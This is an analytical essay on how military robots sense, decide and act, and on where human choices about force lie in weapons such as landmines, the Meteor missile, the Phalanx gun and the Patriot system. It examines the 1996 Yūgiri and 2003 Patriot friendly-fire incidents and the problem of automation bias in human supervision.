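# Sense-think-act robots and where machine decisions to use force are made

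## How a robot senses, decides and acts

A military robot takes in data about its surroundings through sensors, computes a response, carries it out through motors, fins or a gun, and then repeats the process with fresh data. Engineers call this cycle the sense-think-act loop (also sense-plan-act or sense-decide-act), and both robot vacuum cleaners and guided missiles use it. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Navy's research office, defines a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. A remote-controlled toy car does not meet this definition, because its operator does all the thinking. The Predator drone meets it to the extent that it handles some matters, such as navigation, by itself.

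Armed forces have used such loops in weapons for decades, and since 2013 diplomats in Geneva have argued about how far this should go. Much of the argument is about what people still choose once software handles the steps between detecting something and firing at it. A phrase like "the machine decides to kill" can describe several quite different arrangements, which we can tell apart by looking at those steps.

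### The parts of the loop

A robot first gathers data through sensors such as cameras, radars, microphones or pressure plates, which turn features of the world into numbers for software to interpret. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) explain that much of the software for detecting targets works by pattern recognition, comparing the incoming data with example patterns in a computer's memory. In a weapon, the stored pattern is the target profile, meaning the radar signal, speed, heat signature or image pattern that the data must match before the weapon attacks. Real data seldom match a stored pattern exactly, so the software may compute a score for the resemblance, and the designers choose a threshold above which the score counts as a match. Lowering the threshold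 makes the weapon attack more things that are not targets, while raising it makes the weapon miss more things that are.

The interpreted data then goes to the control system, the software that picks an action. This software may be a single rule or a planner that compares thousands of possible routes. Roboticists spent some thirty years on the difference between these two approaches.

In the last stage, actuators turn a command into a physical effect. Electric motors and a weapon's firing circuit are both actuators. Engineers often use the term "end-effector" for the wheel, gripper or gun that the actuator drives. Sensors on the moving parts may send data about the result back to the control system, which closes the feedback loop.

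The parts of a single loop can sit in separate machines. For example, a radar on a hill can send data to a computer in a truck, which commands a launcher in a field. How well the loop works depends heavily on the environment. Boulanin and Verbruggen point out that air and water contain few obstacles and obey well-understood physics, so programmers can model them in advance. On land, the terrain varies, there are many kinds of obstacles, and people and other machines behave unpredictably.

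### Shakey, Brooks and the hybrids

The sense-think-act loop took its classic form in Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. The Computer History Museum calls it the first mobile robot to reason about its actions (*Shakey*). It was a defence project from the start. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency sponsored it through contracts with an Air Force centre, NASA and the Army Research Office, according to *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984).

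A task began when someone typed a goal on a teletype. Shakey's television camera sent pictures by radio to a large computer elsewhere in the building. Software there picked out blocks, wedges and walls and added them to a "world model", a store of logical statements about the rooms and what was in them. A planning program called STRIPS then searched for a sequence of actions that would lead from the state in the model to the goal. Another program, PLANEX, ran the sequence and monitored each step. Each step was a ready-made routine, such as "push" or "go to", made up of elementary commands such as "roll" and "tilt".

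These sense-think-act robots depended heavily on simplified surroundings. *New Approaches to Robotics*, a survey by Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who became the best-known critic of this approach, describes bare rooms with even lighting, dark baseboards to mark where wall met floor, and blocks with a different colour on each face so that the camera could find the edges. The robots were also slow. Brooks reports that one pass through the cycle could often take between one and five minutes, or longer. The planning theory allowed for the delay by assuming that nothing else would happen meanwhile. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), looking back at STRIPS, describe the classical planning problem as one in which the world stays still until a single agent acts on it, an assumption that fails when an enemy is also moving.

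Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, gives the standard account of what went wrong with the sense-plan-act design, in which information flows one way, from sensors to world model to plan to motors. The world may change during planning, leaving the plan out of date before the robot moves. Or one step may turn out differently from what the planner expected, and the robot carries on with steps that no longer fit the situation. Gat mentions "running researcher syndrome", in which researchers chase their robot to reach the emergency stop after it has taken a wrong turn. Shakey did somewhat better because PLANEX and the action routines could recover from some errors, but its planning was still slow.

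Twelve years earlier, *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) had criticised the design itself. Brooks argued that the usual robot is a chain of sensing, mapping, planning, execution and motor control. Its builders must finish every stage before the robot can run at all, and a later change to one stage may force changes in its neighbours. He proposed dividing control into layers that each connect sensors to motors and produce a complete behaviour. The bottom layer only keeps the robot from touching things, the next makes it wander, and the third sends it towards distant places that look reachable. Higher layers handle map-making and planning. A higher layer can suppress a lower layer's signals and substitute its own, but the lower layer keeps running, so the robot still avoids obstacles if the higher layer fails to produce an answer in time.

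Robots of this kind were fast but limited in what they could do. The most ambitious was Herbert, which collected soda cans from offices. According to Gat, there is no record of it ever completing the whole task without a mistake. Other engineers found that upper layers interfered so much with the internal workings of lower ones that a small change at the bottom meant redesigning the whole controller. Brooks had made a similar complaint about the chain. A robot that keeps no record of the past also depends entirely on its current sensor readings. If a smooth wall reflects sonar away from the robot, the wall disappears from the readings, and the robot may drive into it.

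Around 1990 at least three groups, working more or less independently, arrived at the same compromise. Gat describes it as three programs running at the same time. The controller links sensors directly to motors in fast feedback loops and keeps almost no memory. The sequencer keeps a record of what has happened and selects which of the controller's behaviours to run. The deliberator plans more slowly, and the robot may switch behaviours several times before it returns an answer. Such hybrids became the norm. Shakey's own layering also survived in later robots. Robohub's *Shakey is first robot to receive IEEE Milestone award* (2017) quotes the leader of the team behind Stanley, the car that drove itself across the Mojave Desert in 2005, as saying that its core had layers "just like Shakey".

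A weapon with a hybrid architecture would not make its decision at a single moment. A person could read the deliberator's plan and reject it, but nobody can review each cycle of a fast feedback loop. People can influence that layer only through what they build into it beforehand and by switching it off, if they can. Human control over the use of force therefore depends heavily on which layer holds the command to fire.

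### A landmine and a missile

Boulanin and Verbruggen sort the control systems of weapons into two families, reactive and deliberative, and illustrate each with a weapon.

Reactive control follows fixed if-then rules. A landmine, for example, detonates if the weight on it is between X and Y kilogrammes. Its control system consists only of a sensor, a rule and an actuator. Some reactive systems also have a model of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's map of the floor, but they still go directly from situation to action by rule.

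A deliberative system weighs possible actions before it takes one. It combines a model of the world, a value function that assigns numbers to outcomes, and rules for searching among plans. For a robot whose task is to pick up an object, success might score 1, failure 0, and picking the object up and then dropping it 0.5. Boulanin and Verbruggen give the example of the Meteor, an air-to-air missile from the European manufacturer MBDA that attacks aircraft beyond the pilot's sight. To hit a predetermined target, its control system uses sensor data and its model to work out the quickest and most fuel-efficient approach, then tracks the target until it can strike. Such software can handle situations its designers did not foresee, though it still does only what its program prescribes. Weapon designers tend to avoid algorithms that choose at random among solutions, because the same input could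 then produce different behaviour at different times.

The Meteor is much more sophisticated than the mine, but a person chooses the aircraft it attacks. The soldier who buries a mine knows roughly what weight will set it off, but not who will do so or in which year. It could be an enemy infantryman or a farmer. A weapon can select its victim without intelligence if it has a sensor and a rule and someone leaves it switched on and unattended.

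It is hard to draw a firm line between a mine, which just goes off, and a weapon that selects its target, although ordinary English gives some support for one. Automatic target recognition, the software that weapons have used since the 1970s to find targets, also relies on a simple test. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, it checks whether a signature matches a template in the weapon's library. They report an open debate about whether such software should be called "autonomous", since it is technically closer to basic automation. A library of radar signatures discriminates far better than a pressure plate, which makes a very large difference to anyone standing nearby. In both cases, though, people wrote the rule in advance, without knowing exactly what would trigger it.

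*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), distinguishes knowing the process by which a system works from knowing the outcome that will result. A landmine's process is highly predictable, but its outcome is very hard to predict because it depends on who walks past. Better engineering of the mine's rule would therefore not help much. More elaborate software, especially software that learns from data, can add uncertainty about the process as well.

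### Critical functions and the four choices

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select targets (search for, detect, identify or track them) and attack them (use force against, neutralize, damage or destroy them) without human intervention. Selecting and attacking are the critical functions. After a person activates the weapon, it carries them out in response to objects or people that match a general target profile, so the user will not know the specific target, or exactly when and where the attack will occur. The definition does not require intelligence, and the ICRC notes that a weapon with a very simple, "unintelligent" design could still be highly autonomous in its targeting.

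Under the Red Cross definition, a gun bolted to a post can be an autonomous weapon, but an aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not one if a person picks each target. The British defence ministry's 2017 definition reserves the term for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent", which excludes landmines and probably most other weapons in service at the time. Lin and colleagues require a robot to think in a "deliberative, non-mechanical sense", which also excludes landmines. A rule based on either of these definitions would miss weapons that already select their own targets. The Red Cross definition is more useful for finding out who decides what, because it is based on the functions through which people get killed.

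Even so, "select and attack" covers only the later part of what people call a weapon's "decision", which includes at least four choices. First, someone sets the target profile, which defines what kind of thing the weapon may attack. Second, someone activates the weapon, which determines where and when its loop begins to run, and perhaps for how long. The third choice is which particular target to attack, such as a specific aircraft or person. The fourth is whether to release force by commanding the weapon to fire at that target at that moment. Different people may make these choices, years apart, and software may make the last two. The landmine and the Meteor compare as follows.

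| Choice | Landmine | Meteor missile |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the target profile | Designers fix the weight range, long before use | Engineers store the kind of signature the missile can follow |
| Activating the weapon | A soldier lays and arms the mine | The aircrew launches the missile |
| Selecting a particular target | The weight rule, applied to whoever steps on the mine | A person, before launch |
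| Releasing force | The fuze, in the same instant | The aircrew, by launching; software times the final strike |

Launching a Meteor is a single human act that activates the weapon and commits it to a target a person has already selected. The ICRC considers such weapons clearly different from autonomous ones because the user chooses the target, time and place of the attack, even if the weapon takes a while to get there. With the mine, the last human act is arming it, and the explosion may follow an hour or twenty years later. A human took part in both cases, but this is true of every weapon, since somebody must at least build it and switch it on. The claim that "a human is involved" is therefore of little use without specifying which of the four choices the person made and how long before the shot.

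The number of engagements that one activation permits also matters, where an engagement is a use of force against one target. A mine permits only one, while an air-defence gun in automatic mode may carry out dozens after being switched on once.

### Approval, veto and meaningful human control

Militaries that want a person more directly involved in the decision to fire have two basic designs: the weapon either waits for someone's approval or fires unless someone vetoes it in time. These are usually called "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", while "human out of the loop" describes a weapon that nobody can stop once it is running. If the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or a broken radio link, only the veto design fires. A single system may offer both modes, and Boulanin and Verbruggen note that the degree of human control can change during a mission, so the labels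 describe a function at a given time better than a whole machine.

According to the ICRC, a veto is effective only if the operator understands the situation, has enough time to intervene, and has a working means of doing so, such as a communication link or a physical switch. If the time between detection and firing is too short for a person to understand what is on the screen, the operator cannot use the veto effectively. Requiring an operator's approval can also fail, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, a habit known as automation bias. An operator who approves everything the software proposes has left the selection to the software. The ICRC regards supervision with the power to intervene and deactivate as an absolute minimum, but warns that it does not solve every problem.

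These worries motivate the demand for meaningful human control, which is that people keep enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon to decide on its use of force, rather than just be present when it fires. The main question is how much is enough, and the proposed tests differ. But pressing a button is not enough by itself to count as meaningful control, because it also matters who presses it and what they know.

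### How many such weapons there were in 2017

The best-known attempt to count these systems is the SIPRI dataset behind Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey. As of April 2017, it listed 381 military systems with some autonomous function. Of these, 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed, and the status of the other 11 was unclear. Most of the autonomy was unrelated to shooting. The most common use was mobility, in 277 systems, which often meant following a list of coordinates that an operator had typed in.

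At least 154 systems had autonomy in some part of targeting, which could mean as little as tracking an object. SIPRI counts 130 of these as armed and 23 as unarmed. The ICRC calls all 154 "weapon systems", which slightly overstates the number. It reports that 49 of them met its own definition, meaning they could select and attack targets without human intervention. Another 50 used automatic target recognition only to advise human operators, who decided whether to attack.

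These figures are out of date. The ICRC was still relying on them in August 2019, but both the survey and the ICRC's use of it predate the mass use of drones in Ukraine. The figures were incomplete even for their time, since SIPRI concentrated on the largest arms-producing countries, relied on open sources, and left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes because mapping those would have required a separate study. The survey does establish that weapons able to select and attack targets were already in service, and that most were defensive systems that fired by themselves, under human supervision, when an attack came too fast for people to respond.

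## The Phalanx ship gun and firing rules set in advance

The Phalanx is a 20-millimetre Gatling gun, mounted on a warship's deck with its own radars and computer, that shoots at missiles in the last seconds before they hit. It can fire by itself under human supervision. The U.S. Navy first installed it in 1980, on the carrier USS Coral Sea, according to the Navy's 2021 fact file *MK 15*. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns, the navies of 23 allied countries also use it. Both the U.S. Navy and the gun's manufacturer describe it as the only deployed weapon of its type that searches, detects, evaluates, tracks, fires and checks the result without help. That may be partly a sales claim, since Boulanin and Verbruggen describe all such guns, including the Dutch Goalkeeper, as working in much the same way.

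### One engagement, step by step

The crew makes most of its decisions before the radar detects anything. A commander decides whether to activate the gun, and in which mode. Air-defence systems generally offer both an approval mode, like that of the border sentry guns, and a veto mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that close-in guns normally run in veto mode because they are the last line of defence, but there is little information about the rules navies follow.

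The search radar sweeps the air and sea around the ship. *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024), a product brochure from General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, lists moving target indication among the radar's features. This technique filters out echoes from stationary objects. The software then computes a position and velocity for each moving object. The crew may already have ruled out firing into parts of the sky. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that operators of air-defence systems generally enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft during an operation, and use them to mark out zones where it is safe to shoot.

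For each object, the Phalanx software works out whether it is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and how fast it is moving. An object counts as a threat if it is heading for the ship at a speed between a lower and an upper limit. The crew can adjust both limits by hand. If several objects qualify, guns of this type generally target the most imminent danger.

These criteria make up the target profile, and they describe only how an object moves, not what it is or who owns it. A friendly aircraft that flies straight at the ship within the speed limits therefore fits the profile just as a missile does. Larger missile-defence systems often carry "identification, friend or foe" equipment, which sends out a radio query that friendly aircraft answer, but it is uncommon on close-in guns. Even where a ship has it, the equipment can only confirm friends, because an aircraft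 that doesn't answer could be an enemy, an airliner or a friend with a broken radio.

**Tracking.** A second radar follows the chosen object and measures its speed and direction more precisely, so the computer can aim where the object will be when the shells arrive. By now the software has selected a target, and the crew has influenced that choice only through the limits and zones it entered earlier.

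The gun opens fire when the target comes within range. It shoots 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft and 3,000 at small boats and similar threats. Its 1,550-round magazine lasts about 20 seconds at the higher rate.

The software also assesses whether it has destroyed the target, a step called kill assessment. An older fact sheet, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, lists "cease fire" among the automatic functions, so the software also decides when to stop firing. The gun stays active afterwards, and a second missile would restart the sequence without further human action.

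The current version, which the Navy first installed in 1999, also has a camera, mainly for dealing with boats, helicopters and drones. According to *Last line of defense*, a page by the system's main manufacturer, RTX, operators at the control stations can track and identify a target by eye before the gun engages it. If there is time, the crew can therefore check a target's identity, which the radar criteria do not cover.

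### How long a veto lasts

Suppose the radar detects a missile at 5.4 kilometres and the gun opens fire at 1.8 kilometres. These ranges are illustrative, not the gun's actual settings. The operator can veto the shot only while the missile covers the 3.6 kilometres in between, so the time available is 3,600 metres divided by the missile's speed.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 700 m/s |
|---|---|---|
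| From detection to opening fire (time for a veto) | 12 seconds | about 5 seconds |
| From opening fire to impact, if the gun misses | 6 seconds | about 2.6 seconds |
| From detection to impact | 18 seconds | about 7.7 seconds |

These figures overstate the operator's time, because the software uses some of the seconds in the first row. Suppose the software needs two seconds to confirm the track and display it, and the operator needs six to notice the alert, read the screen, remember whether a friendly aircraft is nearby and reach the switch. The operator would finish four seconds before the gun opens fire on the slower missile, but almost three seconds after it opens fire on the faster one. To restore the full twelve seconds at 700 metres a second, the radar would have to detect the missile at 10.2 kilometres.

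The settings can shorten the time further. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996), a newspaper report drawing on the Associated Press, mentions a "hair trigger" setting that lets the gun fire two seconds after detecting a target.

An operator might also not use a veto even when there is time for one. Stopping the gun may let a missile sink the ship, and letting it fire may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. An operator who has five seconds and cannot tell which of the two is approaching has a strong reason to let the gun fire, particularly when the ship's crew expects an attack.

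An engagement in the Red Sea came close to the slower case. On 30 January 2024 the American destroyer USS Gravely shot down an anti-ship cruise missile launched by the Houthis, the Iran-backed rebels in Yemen. US Central Command confirmed this but did not specify whether Gravely was the target, according to The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* (2024). According to four US officials cited in CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, the missile came within a mile of the ship, and Gravely used its Phalanx, the first time a US ship had needed the gun since the Navy began intercepting Houthi missiles late in 2023. Destroyers had stopped the earlier missiles at eight miles or more. Military Times reported that a senior defence official also confirmed the use of the gun but would not say why the ship had not used one of its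 longer-range weapons.

Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, gives the speed of such missiles as about 1,100 kilometres an hour, or roughly 305 metres a second. A mile from the ship, the missile was about five seconds from impact. At eight miles it would have been more than 40 seconds away, enough time for a person to approve a shot. The gun's success at such short range does not prove that it fired without approval, because a crew tracking the missile from further out could have given permission well beforehand.

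### The Red Cross's three conditions

The ICRC's three conditions for an effective veto are awareness of the situation, time to intervene and a means of doing so. The Phalanx easily meets the third, because the operator is on the same ship as the gun and there is no long radio link for an enemy to jam. The ICRC also warns that interrupting an autonomous system can be more dangerous than waiting, and gives the example of an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air. Interrupting the Phalanx can be similarly dangerous, because switching off the gun does not stop the missile.

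In the example, the operator has barely enough time to intervene when the missile flies at 300 metres a second, and too little at 700. The ICRC points out that air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate the systems. It suggests designing weapons so that the operator always gets an alert, and enough time to intervene, before an attack begins. On a Phalanx, that safeguard would keep the gun from firing at the fast missiles it is there to stop. A navy has to accept either that nobody can veto those shots or that some of the missiles will get through.

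Awareness is harder to judge because it depends so much on what the crew knew before the alert. An operator who is already sure that no friendly or civilian aircraft is nearby hardly needs the twelve seconds, but one who is unsure cannot find out in five seconds. The unsure operator will probably go along with the software because of automation bias, which the Patriot shootings of 2003 illustrate better. An aircraft does give the crew more time than a missile. At 340 knots, or about 175 metres a second, it would take around 20 seconds to cover the same 3.6 kilometres. The plane in the best-documented accident with this gun was flying at that speed.

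### The Yūgiri and the A-6

On 4 June 1996, during the Rim of the Pacific naval exercise, an American A-6E Intruder attack aircraft was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The plane was flying at 700 feet in clear weather. The destroyer's crew was supposed to identify the jet, then find the target behind it and fire live ammunition at the target. The Phalanx hit the jet instead. Both aviators ejected without serious injury, and a boat from the Yūgiri picked them up within minutes. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives the fullest account.

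Japanese defence officials at first suspected the gun, saying that it was supposed to be programmed so that it could not shoot down the plane and that something had gone wrong. Four months later, a Defense Agency investigation blamed the gunnery officer and the captain. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reports that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before anyone had contacted the plane to confirm its position, and that the captain failed to notice the mistake. Aviation Week's *Friendly-Fire Probe Continues* likewise reports that Japan's naval chief attributed the accident to crew error, not mechanical failure.

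A person gave the order too early; the gun did not override its crew. But the gun's own criteria probably could not have caught the error, because the software measures speed and course, and a plane and the target it tows on a cable have the same speed and nearly the same course. Marking the plane's part of the sky as off limits would have protected it, but only if the crew knew where the plane was, which the gunnery officer had not confirmed.

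Accounts conflict on the length of the cable, which determines how easy it should have been to tell the jet from the target. American officials said that the target trailed about two and a half miles behind the jet, while a Japanese defence official said the cable was 100 metres long. At 340 knots, the American figure would put the target more than 20 seconds behind the jet, so the crew would have lost little by waiting for confirmation. The Japanese figure would put it only about half a second behind, which would make the exercise itself dangerous, whoever gave the order.

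Even so, the official finding attributes the failure to the crew's poor awareness of the situation. The gun fired under a human order, but the officer who gave it did not know where the plane was. A longer veto period would have helped only if someone on board had used it to check the plane's position.

### The case for such guns, and a reply

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, found that at least 30 countries had defensive weapons with supervised autonomous modes, used to protect bases and vehicles from attacks that leave a human too little time to respond. Boulanin and Verbruggen, who included longer-range systems, found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defences.

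There is a good case for setting the Phalanx's firing rules in advance. The task is narrow, since the software only has to recognise something fast coming straight at the ship, and radar measures speed and course well. The intended target is usually a missile with nobody in it. There are fewer civilians at sea than in a town, and the ICRC notes that crews mostly turn on autonomous modes for limited periods. Above all, no sailor could detect, aim and fire in the time available, and leaving the gun off puts everyone aboard at risk, which anyone who objects to the Phalanx on principle has to justify.

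Most of these reassuring facts, however, are about the setting. The loop of radar, computer and gun would run the same way over a crowded strait or next to an airport. The ICRC says that a system that behaves predictably in one environment may not do so in another, and that predictability is not an inherent property of a system's design. The gun's land version, the Centurion C-RAM, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, shows how the setting matters. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, it can engage only incoming projectiles in the air, whereas the ship's gun can also fire at surface craft, and the difference seems to come mainly from the higher risk on land of hitting the wrong thing.

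The area around a warship can also contain civilians. On 3 July 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, using its Aegis combat system, which is much larger than the Phalanx. Defenders of automation can fairly point out that the information from Aegis was correct. Boulanin and Verbruggen relate that the system showed an aircraft climbing and sending signals on a civilian frequency, but the crew, under stress, took it for an attacking fighter.

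The reply means that calling the Phalanx acceptable is an incomplete judgement, though it does not show that navies should give up the gun. The gun's safety depends on choices that its crew can change in a few moments: where the ship is when they activate it, how long they leave it on, which zones they mark and what speeds they allow. A rule that approved the gun by name, without limiting these choices, would also allow a ship moored under the approach to a civilian runway to run it in automatic mode with the lower speed limit set below an airliner's landing speed.

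## The Patriot shootings of 2003

In March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, the crew of an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet. They had about a minute to stop the mistaken shot, compared with the five or twelve seconds a Phalanx operator may have. In April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The two shootings killed three airmen, and both began when software falsely reported a missile.

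### Two modes of firing

The Patriot is a land-based system that the US Army uses against aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. A radar tracks objects in the air, operators in a control station watch the results on screens, and launchers fire interceptor missiles. Together these form a battery, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each engagement. In automatic mode, the system engages unless the operator vetoes it. An operator can also abort the missile in flight.

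John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s. By his account, the Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A high risk of mistaken shots seemed acceptable in a nuclear war. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft and the radar tracks are more ambiguous. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that its algorithms were too "brittle" for ordinary air threats, meaning they handled unusual situations unreliably. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

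That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to handle each step of an engagement. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootings, and Hawley thinks the Army came home trusting the automatic mode far more than was justified.

### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Its pilot had just begun to descend, following the published speeds and heights. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles.

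The battery's radar tracked the jet, and the software compared its flight profile and other characteristics with stored criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions. The criteria were very broad because programmers had written them to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and designed around the known threat from Iraq.

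The lack of a friendly reply to a radio query was one of the criteria. Coalition forces used several modes of identification, friend or foe (IFF), including the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification, but the Tornado did not answer. The Board concluded that the aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and that certain power failures might not trigger a warning in the cockpit. The ground crew had tested the equipment before take-off and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, so neither airman knew about the fault.

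The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them, and the query had received no reply. The software had already used the lack of a reply to classify the track, so it could not also confirm that classification, even though the two looked like separate warnings.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and they fired. FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command report, gives the range as 25 kilometres. The Board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting seemed dangerous, since a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for the battery's radar.

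The crew also had little outside help. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. It called the battery's operation "autonomous", and FlightGlobal reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode". Here the word means that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that it fired by itself.

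It is less clear whether the crew approved the shot or just did not stop it. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, which suggests approval. But Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode for both shootings, and a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating protocol in the war was "largely automatic". The difference may not have mattered much here, because a crew that trusted the classification would have let the missile launch in either mode.

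### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted another check before any further shots. According to Hawley, batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. In effect, this was an improvised approval design, in which the software could still select a target but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

In April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot in the rush.

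The interceptor was a PAC-3, which has its own seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile to find, and the seeker locked on to the F/A-18. The Register (2004) reported that the pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted. He thinks the board showed hindsight bias in claiming there was enough evidence to stop the missile, and that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

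In the F/A-18 shooting, the software reported a missile where there was none, an officer gave an order without realising its effect, and the interceptor's seeker found the jet. Unlike the Tornado, the F/A-18 never matched a missile profile. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that in a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar without killing anyone.

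### Eleven engagements and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board nonetheless judged the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

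Even a very accurate system can be dangerous when many friendly aircraft are around. Patriot mistakenly shot two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But it engaged only 11 targets (nine missiles and those two aircraft), so an operator who knew only that the system was about to engage something would have faced an 18 per cent chance of a mistake. That figure comes from a small sample and leaves out any false alarms at which crews held their fire.

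Similar arithmetic applies to IFF. If one friendly flight in a hundred failed to answer a query, then with 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, 40 would fail to answer for every missile. A missing answer would therefore be weak evidence of an enemy unless the flight profile ruled out nearly all of those 40, and the Patriot's profile was very broad. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

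### Automation bias

In laboratory experiments, psychologists have studied automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. Hawley uses the related term "automation misuse" for unwarranted trust in automation and lists it as a major contributor to the Patriot shootings.

According to Hawley, such trust builds up when a system works well for a long time. Its operators come to believe that it is always right, and they stop checking it. It is also hard to stay alert when nothing is happening. The general who asked for his study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who has only been monitoring has to spend part of that minute working out what is going on before deciding whether to intervene.

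The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little evidence to check beyond the system's output, since they lacked both the Mode 1 codes and the wider picture of the airspace, so "bias" is not quite the right word for their trust in it. Trusting the system was also official policy. The British Board found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that this crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Telling them to pay more attention would not have helped much.

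Operators can also trust automation too little. Hawley points out that a crew that insists on checking every engagement could be overwhelmed if many ballistic missiles attack at once. Operators therefore need to know when the software is likely to be wrong, which is much harder to teach than general suspicion.

### Why supervision takes more training

Hawley argues that automation often requires operators to be more skilled. The software takes over the routine work that would have kept them in practice and leaves them the unusual cases that it handles badly. To intervene, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, which takes a deep knowledge of how the algorithms reach their results, and then act quickly, using skills that may have faded. Simulators help only up to a point, because it is difficult to train people for the extreme situations in which they need to intervene.

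After 1991, the Army reduced both the experience of its crews and their training. Its own inquiry later criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley had warned of these problems in a 1992 working paper, and he recalls one of the Army's investigators telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even with a "warm body" at the controls.

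Hawley is not confident, however, that better training would be enough. He admits that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this kind of supervision, and he thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If he is right, armies also need to limit where and when they use automatic modes. He does not want to ban these modes, which he considers clearly necessary against mass missile attacks.

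*Machine Failing* (2024), which examines both the Patriot shootings and the Vincennes, traces such accidents to how armed forces buy and develop software. Hawley partly agrees, criticising a process in which the Pentagon fixes detailed requirements at the start and leaves most serious testing until the design is nearly complete, when it is too late to change much. The Patriot's overly broad missile criteria are easier to explain as a failure of development than of the crew.

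### What changed

The first big change came after the second shooting. Hawley writes that the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to request this, so the rule practically took the Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

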